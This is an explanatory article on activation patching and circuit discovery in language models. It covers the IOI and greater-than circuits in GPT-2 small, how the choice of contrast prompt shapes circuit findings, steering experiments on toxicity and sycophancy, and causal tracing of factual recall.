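# Activation patching, information flow and the reliability of circuit claims about language models

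## What circuits are and how activation patching looks for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. In much of this research on language models, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. The usual evidence comes from activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Most of the founding work dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were applying the same methods to models with several billion parameters.

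### The model as a graph

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. The models in this literature are transformers, and circuit research relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, that starts as an encoding of the token. In each layer, the model's components compute new vectors and add them to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and what one component adds stays there unless a later one adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the sum at the final position into logits.

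The components are attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and each earlier one, and the matches determine how much of each position's value it copies to the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

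Since everything goes into one sum, a component's input is the total of whatever earlier components have written. The model can therefore be described as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from one node to another whenever the first node's output is part of the second node's input. For example, a head in layer 2 has a direct edge to a head in layer 9. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges.

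Some researchers use single neurons, or features that a second network has learned to pick out, as nodes instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. This makes the graph much larger. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models that each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 MLP neurons.

### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The clean prompt could be, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The contrast prompt is the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so it should end in "John".

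In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and stores the output of every component. In the contrast run, the researcher feeds in the contrast prompt and records the answer. In the patched run, the model gets the contrast prompt again, but at one chosen component the researcher overwrites the output with the one stored from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation carry on from there. With invented numbers, and with head A as the chosen component, the result might look like this:

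| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Contrast | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |
| Contrast, with head A's clean output | 13.8 | 13.3 | 0.5 |

The logit difference is the score of the right answer on the clean prompt minus the score of the chosen wrong one. To compare components, researchers rescale it:

recovery = (patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast)

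For head A this is (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the contrast answer unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. If patching head B gives a logit difference of −1.9, its recovery is 0.02 and it looks irrelevant. If patching head C gives −3.0, its recovery is −0.2, which means that its clean output pushes the answer the wrong way. The researcher repeats the patched run for every head, or for every head at every position, to get a map of scores.

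The logit difference has become the usual measure partly because it doesn't change when a component raises both names' logits equally, so it reflects the choice between the names. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring plain probability can miss components like head C, which make the right answer less likely.

Because of the same cancelling, the map misses processing that the two prompts share. Both prompts mention two people and call for a name next, so the parts of the model that determine that a name is due behave alike in both runs and score near zero. A different contrast prompt can produce a different map. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used a similar pair of prompts and patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching changed the output only at the position of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the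 final position. These results show where the information about who is giving is located, but not what the model does with it.

### Noising, denoising and ablation

The example above is denoising, which means patching clean values into the contrast run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising means patching contrast values into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour.

It would be natural to expect the two to agree, and often they don't. Suppose that noising head A lowers the clean logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.6, a loss of 0.08 on the same scale, although denoising it recovered 0.5. Both numbers can be right. If another head carries the same information, head A is enough to restore much of the answer and yet the clean run hardly misses it. Now suppose instead that the answer needs two heads together. Denoising either one alone restores nothing, while noising either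 one does full damage. So a score near zero in one direction is weak grounds for saying that a component doesn't matter. (Causal tracing is a variant of denoising in which random noise on the input, in place of a contrast prompt, supplies the damaged run.)

Ablation means removing a component's information. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on the output's average size. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that it gave noisy results. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. Counterfactual ablation substitutes the component's output on a contrast prompt; it is noising, usually applied to many components at once. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods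 of finding circuits, bases its evaluations on counterfactual ablation. One argument for this method is that every component takes only values that it would take on some real input.

### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If patching head A moves the answer, head A may have acted on the logits directly, or changed what a later head did. Path patching separates the two. Wang and colleagues introduced it for a sender head and one or more receivers:

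1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the outputs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with every head held at its clean output, except the sender, which gets its contrast output. The MLP blocks recompute as usual.
3. Note what the receiver's input would be in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time, changing only that input to the receiver, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the sender can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP blocks.

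Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. Their device is easy to see in a network with two blocks, f0 and f1, where each block adds its result to the stream. The output is

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

and the input x appears in it four times, once for every route from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the four as separate inputs. They feed the clean prompt to the routes that a hypothesis calls important and the contrast prompt to the others, and then check how much the output has changed. A claim about a circuit becomes a list of routes that someone else can test.

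### Attribution patching for larger models

All of this needs a fresh run for every component or edge, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that a full sweep can cost too much on the largest models. Attribution patching estimates the results with calculus instead. It takes the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a component's output, which gives the effect of a very small change, and multiplies it by the difference between the clean and contrast outputs. Two forward passes and one backward pass then score every component together. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold saving for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored edges in this way, which is edge attribution patching or EAP:

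score of the edge from u to v = (contrast output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss at the input of v)

The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two prompts, which it doesn't. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and true patching scores (R² = 0.27), although EAP was still good at identifying the edges of circuits already found by hand. EAP can also miss an edge when the gradient is near zero at the clean value, even if a full swap would change the answer a great deal. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs (five in their experiments). Li and Subramani still used it in 2026, for models of two to four billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues modified attribution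 patching to reduce the number of missed components. Nanda himself recommended using these scores to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with more rigorous methods.

### Indirect object identification

Two behaviours of GPT-2 small recur throughout this literature. The better known is indirect object identification, or IOI, the task in the Mary and John sentence. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the giver's name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

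They worked backwards from the logits with path patching. First they looked for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on towards the input. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the jobs refer to the Mary and John sentence.

| Group | Heads | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|
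| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
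| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, the person who gives. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where Nanda's patching shows the information moving to the final position.

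For contrast prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the templates but used three unrelated names. For example, Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives a drink. No name repeats, and there is no obvious recipient. They used these prompts for path patching and averaged over them for mean ablation. Some name always repeats in ordinary IOI prompts, so averaging over those would have left that information in the ablated heads. They averaged within each template so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

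The IOI circuit consists only of attention heads, 26 in total. When Wang and colleagues ablated every other head, the model kept 87% of its full logit difference. They left the rest of the model intact in that test, including the MLP blocks. When they ablated every MLP block after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

### Greater-than

The other example involves comparing numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. Because there are many right answers, they measured a probability difference, which is the total probability of the years above the start year minus the total for the rest. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. Their contrast prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to "01", so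 a component running on it favours any year above 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

Using path patching, they found a circuit of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11. In their account, the heads bring the start year to the final position, and the last three MLP blocks raise the probability of years after it. MLP block 8 acts mostly through those three blocks. When everything outside the circuit received the "01" prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, which they calculate as 89.5% of the original.

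### The faithfulness ratio

Percentages of this kind measure faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. In the edge version that Hanna and colleagues described in 2024, every component receives clean values along the edges in the circuit and contrast values along all the others. Mueller and colleagues use this ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

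Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" is the model with all its components ablated. A ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers no more of the behaviour than the empty model does, and a ratio of 1 means it gives the same logit difference as the full model.

With counterfactual ablation, the empty circuit is the contrast run, so the ratio is the recovery score for a whole set of components. In the invented example, the full model scores 3.0 and the empty circuit scores −2.0, so a circuit that scores 2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers, for instance, could do better at IOI than the full model.

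The 87% for IOI and the 89.5% for greater-than are older, simpler figures. Each compares the circuit's score with the full model's without subtracting the score of an empty circuit, so neither is directly comparable with f. They also aren't comparable with each other, because the IOI figure is based on logits and the greater-than figure on probabilities.

### What a circuit paper may be claiming

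"We found the circuit for this task" can stand for several claims, and the evidence for one may do nothing for the next.

The most modest claim about a circuit is that its components matter, and noising or ablating them tests this. Hanna and colleagues tested their greater-than circuit by giving it the "01" prompts and the rest of the model the normal ones, and the probability difference fell to −36.6%. This is strong evidence that the model needs those components for the task, but it doesn't show that they are specific to it, because damaging components that every task relies on would have much the same effect.

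To claim that these components are also sufficient, researchers have to ablate the rest of the model and show that the behaviour remains. A faithfulness score measures how much of it does. Sufficiency is relative to what the researchers left running, so the 26 IOI heads are sufficient given all the MLP blocks.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that localisation, which finds the components that matter, does not consider what those components compute. The names in the IOI table describe what each group of heads does, so they need separate evidence, and some groups have more than others. The evidence for the name movers is good. They put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and when Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the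 duplicate token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues list checks that they did not have time to run. Earlier work had described induction heads as continuing a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit they seem to pass on the position of the first "John", so a head's known role elsewhere is not a reliable guide to its role here.

The most ambitious claim is that the model solves the task this way in general, and no experiment on a single set of prompts can establish it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the dataset part of the definition of a behaviour because an explanation that holds on one dataset may fail on another. Hanna and colleagues tried their greater-than circuit on other sentences. It recovered 98.8% of performance on prompts about something that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a bare list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%,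 until they added another MLP block and two more heads. When they reversed the sentence to give the end year and ask for the start, GPT-2 small used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. The circuit does work beyond its original template, but the name "greater-than circuit" overstates what it does, because it also runs when the answer should be smaller.

Wang and colleagues tested their own account in a similar way. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small ranked the giver's name above the recipient's 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. They had used the proposed algorithm to predict a failure on prompts outside the original set, and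 this is better evidence for the algorithm than another high score on the same templates would have been. They did not predict the details of the failure, however. On the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arises in the prompts used to find the circuit.

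## How the contrast prompt decides what patching finds

The behaviour under study settles what the clean prompt looks like, but the researcher can write many different contrast prompts to go with it. Critics of activation patching argue that this choice makes its results unreliable. Their argument goes like this:

- Patching can't detect a component whose output is the same on both prompts.
- The answer may depend on components of this kind.
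- Which components these are depends on the contrast prompt, and a person chooses that.
- So a circuit found by patching partly reflects a person's choice, and not only the model.

### Components with the same output on both prompts

A component whose output is the same on the clean and contrast prompts gets a patching score of 0, even if the answer relies on it completely. Let c be the component's output at some position on the clean prompt, and c′ its output at the same position on the contrast prompt. Denoising overwrites c′ with c. If the two are equal, the patched run is identical to the contrast run, so the recovery is 0. Noising has no effect for the same reason. Attribution patching also gives 0, with or without averaged gradients, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between c and c′.

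Suppose, for example, that a model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the product of two components' outputs, g × n. The value of g is 1 when the sentence calls for a name and 0 when it doesn't. The value of n is positive when the sentence points to Mary and negative when it points to John. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | g | n | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 3 | 3 |
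| Contrast with Mary as the giver | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Contrast that doesn't call for a name | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When Mary is the giver in the contrast prompt, patching n gives a recovery of 1 and patching g gives 0. When the contrast prompt doesn't call for a name, the scores are reversed. Both experiments use the same model and clean prompt, and the preference for "Mary" requires both n and g.

Faithfulness scores have the same limitation when researchers ablate with contrast values. If Mary is the giver in the contrast prompt, a circuit that contains only n gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1, because ablation sets g to 1, its original value.

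In a real model, a component that does the same thing on both prompts usually gets a very small score instead of exactly 0, because its two outputs are rarely exactly equal. A score near 0 can also mean that no later component uses the difference, or that a backup component makes up for it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". Backup components aside, this is reasonable for the information that separates Paris from Rome, but it doesn't follow for information the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a place.

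Patching has nothing to find if the contrast prompt has the same answer as the clean one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for discovering and testing circuits, can generate contrast prompts automatically, but some of its strategies only paraphrase the clean prompt or add a distracting phrase. The toolkit logs a warning if such a pair is used for circuit discovery, because attribution patching would have no signal. These pairs are instead useful for checking whether a circuit's effect persists after a superficial change to the prompt.

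### Previous token heads

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use evidence from GPT-2 small to argue against patching. Their method needs only one ordinary run, and works backwards from the prediction, keeping the connections that supply a large enough share of each sum. They count a head as activated on a prompt if the method keeps at least one of its connections, and compare how often each head is activated on clean prompts and on contrast prompts.

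For IOI, Ferrando and Voita used contrast prompts with three different names, as Wang and colleagues had. On the clean prompts, they found mostly the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with several generic heads that are outside it and were active on nearly every prompt. The generic heads did not appear in the difference between clean and contrast prompts. Ferrando and Voita point out that the previous token heads are also important for both kinds of prompt, and conclude that the previous token heads are not specific to IOI.

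Patching can detect previous token heads on this task. Wang and colleagues' circuit, which they found with the same kind of contrast, includes two of them. These heads record "John" on the clean prompt and "Bob" on a contrast prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol, and patching can detect that difference in output. The heads are equally active on both prompts, so they cancel out when activation frequencies are subtracted.

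The generic heads are a better example for the critics. If these heads write nearly the same thing whatever the names are, patching with this contrast can't find them. But how often they activate doesn't show whether they do, or whether the answer would change without them.

Some contrast prompts should hide a previous token head from patching. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which is about training a model so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, includes an induction task. A pair of words, A B, appears four times with filler in between, and then A appears alone, so the model should continue with B. The contrast prompt replaces every B with a third word, C. At the position of B or C, a previous token head records that A came just before. An induction head uses that record to find the word it should copy, so the answer depends on it. But because the record is the same in both prompts,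 patching the previous token head at that position should have almost no effect.

For IOI, *Circuit Condensation* uses a contrast prompt that replaces the second mention of the giver with a third name, so no name repeats. Patching can therefore find components that detect a repeated name. The induction contrast preserves the repetition, so it tends to hide the components that detect it. Both contrasts are sensible for their tasks, but someone who compared the two circuits without knowing that the contrasts differ could easily conclude that the model detects repetition in only one of the tasks.

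### Greater-than with 01 and with 00

Ferrando and Voita base their conclusion about patching mainly on the greater-than task. When they ran their own method on Hanna and colleagues' "01" prompts, all the heads that were important for the original task were still important. When they changed the year's ending to "00", the greater-than heads became less important. They say the "01" result contradicts the original work but is to be expected, because choosing a year after 1701 still requires a comparison. They conclude from the difference between "01" and "00" that patching is fragile and its results are subjective, since they depend on the template a person chooses.

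The "01" result doesn't contradict the original work, because Hanna and colleagues chose "01" to make the components favour the wrong years, not to switch the heads off. Their method relies on the components being active on both prompts and producing different outputs.

They also multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and found that the highest-scoring token was the start year. A head that reads 1732 therefore writes something like "32", and on the contrast prompt it writes something like "01". Ferrando and Voita's measure detects that the head is in use on both prompts, but not that its output has changed.

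In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues tested separately what the heads attend to and what they copy. Patching the heads' values with "01" input completely disrupted the circuit's performance, while patching the queries and keys reduced it by only 15%. They also found that attention to the start year was rather low when the year ended in 01. The contrast therefore changes both the year that the heads copy and how strongly they attend to it, but most of the effect comes from the change in year.

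Ferrando and Voita's test does not show that patching is fragile, because their figures for "01" and "00" are activation frequencies from their own method. To show that patching results change with the contrast, they would have to patch with "00" prompts and compare the resulting circuit with the "01" circuit. There is some reason to think that the same heads would appear in both. If a head writes "32" on the clean prompt, its output changes whether it writes "01" on the contrast prompt or hardly responds, as with "00", so patching could detect it in either case.

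GPT-2 encodes frequent numbers, including multiples of 100, as single tokens, so "17" followed by a separate "00" never occurs when it processes normal text. Hanna and colleagues excluded such years for this reason. The "01" and "00" prompts require almost the same comparison, since 98 two-digit endings come after 01 and 99 come after 00. The heads may have been less active on "00" because the input was unnatural, not because the task no longer needed a comparison. Attention may also fade gradually for very low years, since it was already weak at 01. The activation frequencies are consistent with each of these explanations.

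The critics are right that the "01" contrast leaves something out. Both prompts call for an end year later than the start year. A component that responds to this and writes the same output whatever the start year is scores 0. Hanna and colleagues found the part of the model that depends on the value of the start year, which may not be everything the model uses for the task.

Finding the rest would take a contrast prompt that switches the comparison off, which is hard to write for GPT-2 small. The model runs the same circuit on the reversed sentence and on years BC, where the later year has the smaller number. Hanna and colleagues also tried random lists of four-digit numbers, where any continuation would have been acceptable, but on short lists the model still mostly produced larger numbers, using the same circuit. With the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for the start year's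 last two digits, the model used different components but just repeated those digits. That prompt also differs from the original sentence in so many ways that a comparison of the two would be hard to interpret.

### The contrast as a choice of question

Defenders of patching accept that it only traces the difference between two prompts, and consider this its main strength. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The model's internal values carry many facts about this prompt, including that it is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Zero ablation will affect the model if the component is relevant to any of these facts. With patching, the researcher can vary one fact and hold the others constant:

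- An Italian version of the prompt locates where the model represents the language.
- "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark and recall facts about it.
- Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact to recall.

On this view, the blind spot that critics describe is an experimental control. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", components that detect a political leader, or that detect that the answer is a country, do not show up in the results. This helps a researcher study how the model tells the two leaders apart, but a full account of how it answers the question would require other contrasts as well.

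Heimersheim and Nanda list several contrasts for IOI and what each one traces. Applied to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", their list looks like this:

| Change | Names in the contrast prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Alice and Bob; Bob gives | Where the model represents which names they are |
| The other person gives | Mary and John; Mary gives | Who the recipient is, and the position of that name |
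| The two names trade places throughout | John and Mary; Mary gives | Who the recipient is, with the position unchanged |
| A third person gives | Mary and John; Alice gives | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Three new names | Alice and Bob; Carol gives | All the relevant components |

A component can legitimately score high in one row and near 0 in another. For example, a component that records only the position of the recipient's name should score high when the contrast prompt makes the other person the giver, but near 0 when the two names are swapped throughout, which leaves that position unchanged.

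"All the relevant components" in the last row is too strong. Every prompt in the table should be followed by a name, so none of the five experiments can detect a component that only signals that a name comes next. The three-name contrast reveals more components than the others do, but only those that respond to which names appear and whether one repeats.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to make small changes to the prompt when exploring, because this helps narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend testing its faithfulness with a wide range of contrast prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to use.

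They also suggest using several sets of contrast prompts if necessary, and illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the contrast replaces "Nobel" with a random word, the head copies the wrong word, so patching detects the head. If the contrast replaces "Peace" instead, the head still copies "Nobel", so its output doesn't change and it scores 0. Someone who used only the second contrast would miss a head that the model needs to produce the answer. Using both contrasts shows that the head is needed and which word it depends on.

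Mueller and colleagues go further in their 2025 benchmark, *MIB*, saying that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. Their example is an IOI contrast that replaces a name with a randomly selected one. The task then becomes choosing the right recipient over a random name, rather than simply producing the right recipient. If they are right, researchers who find different circuits using different contrasts may not be contradicting each other, because they studied different tasks. *MIB* assigns fixed contrast prompts to every clean prompt so that it compares all methods on the same tasks. Only some of these contrasts change the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, for instance, they may change the answer letters or the order of the options.

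This is a good but partial answer to the charge that patching is subjective. A person chooses the question, but once the contrast is public, anyone can repeat the experiment and should get the same result. However, researchers have limited freedom in choosing the question, because many methods compare the two runs position by position and so need prompts with the same number of tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that EAP, EAP-IG and its own method all require a paired contrast prompt, and it builds each one as a minimal change that removes the important cue and preserves the length. It is hard to write a prompt that no longer calls for a name but has the same length and nearly the same words, so researchers most often leave constant the facts that are hardest to vary.

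A researcher can list what they changed between two prompts, but not everything the contrast holds constant, because they can't list everything the model represents about both prompts. The shared facts are easy to name in the Merkel example, but in a less familiar task the researcher may not know what the contrast tests until they try a different contrast.

### How to word a finding

Heimersheim and Nanda say that a positive patching result identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts, but is not evidence about behaviour outside the set of prompts tested. Researchers and their readers often drop this qualification. They name a circuit after a behaviour, such as "the greater-than circuit", even though the evidence concerns a particular change to the prompt.

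A circuit claim is more accurate when it includes the contrast. The greater-than claim would then be that these heads and MLP blocks carry the effect of the start year's last two digits on the choice of end year, in sentences of this form. The IOI claim would be that these heads explain most of the difference between a sentence in which the giver's name has already appeared and one with three different names. Including the contrast also makes clear what a follow-up experiment should vary.

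Negative findings need more care. If patching a head has no effect with one contrast, that alone doesn't show that the head plays no part in the task. To support that further claim, a researcher would have to rule out backup components and also either show that the head's output differs between the prompts or ablate the head in a way that doesn't depend on the contrast. Comparing the outputs takes little extra work, because a patching experiment already stores them from both runs. If they are nearly equal, the experiment hasn't tested that head.

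The description should also include the template and the method of corruption. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrasing both prompts can yield a very different circuit, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding random noise.

### Changing the contrast set

Two papers from 2026 measured how much a circuit changes when researchers keep everything else the same and change the contrast. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, wanted circuits for steering, which means adding vectors to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less common. They don't use patching. Their nodes are learned features, and they draw an edge between features in neighbouring layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions in the residual stream are similar enough. Each edge gets this score:

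score = frequency on target prompts − frequency on contrast prompts

They keep up to 30 of the highest-scoring edges, average the directions of the features involved in each layer, and steer the model with these averages. The contrast is a whole set of prompts rather than a matched partner for each clean prompt. The subtraction still works like patching in that an edge equally common in both sets gets a score of 0.

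The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on toxic text and sycophancy. For toxic text, the original contrast set was harmless prompts from the same collection. They measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which the user has already expressed a view. They replaced the contrast set with a new draw from the same source, with text from Wikipedia (WikiText), or with general web text (OpenWebText). They also re-split the examples at random, which changes the target prompts as well. In the table, edge overlap is the number of edges a circuit shares with the original circuit, divided by the number that appear in either one. Reduction is how much steering, at its best strength, lowered the score for the unwanted behaviour.

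| Contrast set | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New draw, same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| WikiText | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random re-split (average of two) | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

With web text as the contrast, the toxicity circuit had almost no edges in common with the original, but steering with it still reduced toxicity. The steering vectors changed much less than the edges, and their cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.60 (1 would mean the same direction). Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which makes the result less sensitive to which edges are in the circuit. Steering therefore worked with either contrast, but the two contrasts gave almost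 entirely different answers about which features and connections produce toxic text.

For sycophancy, discovery failed completely with both sets of unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the method can't isolate sycophancy when the contrast prompts don't share the multiple-choice format. Ordinary prose lacks the questions' layout, their answer options and a user with an opinion, so features for any of these can score highly. A contrast therefore needs to share enough with the clean prompts to exclude components unrelated to the behaviour, but not so much that it hides components that matter.

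The new draw from the same source is harder to explain. For sycophancy, its edge overlap with the original was about the same as that of the random re-splits, but it lost most of the steering effect, while the re-splits lost none. Edge overlap is evidently a poor guide to whether a circuit will work. Some of the variation is also unrelated to the kind of contrast. When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew their examples from fixed pools, the two resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, both far above 0.07 or 0.

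The second test used attribution patching, so it bears more directly on the methods under dispute, although the models process proteins and not text. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied models that predict missing amino acids in a protein sequence. In their task, a segment of the sequence occurs twice, sometimes with small differences, and the model has to fill in one hidden amino acid by consulting the other copy. Each contrast damages that other copy. They compared several ways of doing this on a model called ESM-3:

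- replacing each amino acid with the one most similar to it, according to a standard table of evolutionary substitutions called BLOSUM62
- replacing half of them with the least similar ones
- shuffling the segment
- masking all of it

They first checked that these changes damaged the model's predictions much more than the same changes to a segment at the same distance on the other side. Then they searched for a circuit with each contrast, setting the circuit size so that faithfulness reached 85%. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other contrasts contained most of the same components. They also searched for single neurons in the version of the task where the two copies differ slightly. Of the neurons found with the similar-replacement contrast, 83.29% were also found with the shuffled contrast. They conclude that the choice of contrast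 affects the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism.

All of these contrasts vary the same fact: whether the model can read the answer from the other copy. The experiment is good evidence that how a researcher removes a given fact matters little, but it doesn't test whether the choice of fact matters. Using Wikipedia text in the sycophancy test changed which fact was removed, so the two papers don't disagree.

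The circuits found with the similar-replacement contrast may be smaller because the contrast hides part of them. An amino acid and its closest substitute often share biochemical properties, so a neuron that responds to a whole group of similar amino acids may have the same output on both prompts and drop out. Pomerants and colleagues instead think this contrast is better at ranking the relevant components. The 83.29% figure can't settle this, because it measures how many of the neurons found with one contrast reappear with the other, not how many the first contrast missed.

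Pomerants and colleagues also tested the circuit from each contrast for faithfulness under the other contrasts. If similar replacements had hidden heads or MLP blocks that the answer needs, ablating everything outside the circuit with values from a shuffled or masked segment should have damaged those components and lowered the score. The scores remained comparable, which supports their reading at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks. The test is less informative about neurons, because the circuits for the version with slightly different copies contain most of the MLP blocks, and any neuron that the contrast had hidden in one of those blocks would have kept its clean value.

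## Causal tracing of factual recall and what corruption does to the result

Causal tracing is the variant of denoising that corrupts the input with random noise. Researchers have used it mainly to study how models recall facts, such as completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Its results are the main evidence for the well-known claim that language models store facts in the MLP blocks of their middle layers. Later researchers have questioned both the results and whether they show where facts are stored.

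### Three runs with a noisy subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They divided each fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in) and an object (Seattle), and ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they gave the model the prompt and stored every internal state.
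2. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of the model's embeddings, so the model could no longer tell what the subject was.
3. In the restored run, they used the noisy embeddings again, but put back the clean state at one position and one layer, and let the later layers carry on from there.

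They measured the results with the probability of the right object:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token and layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

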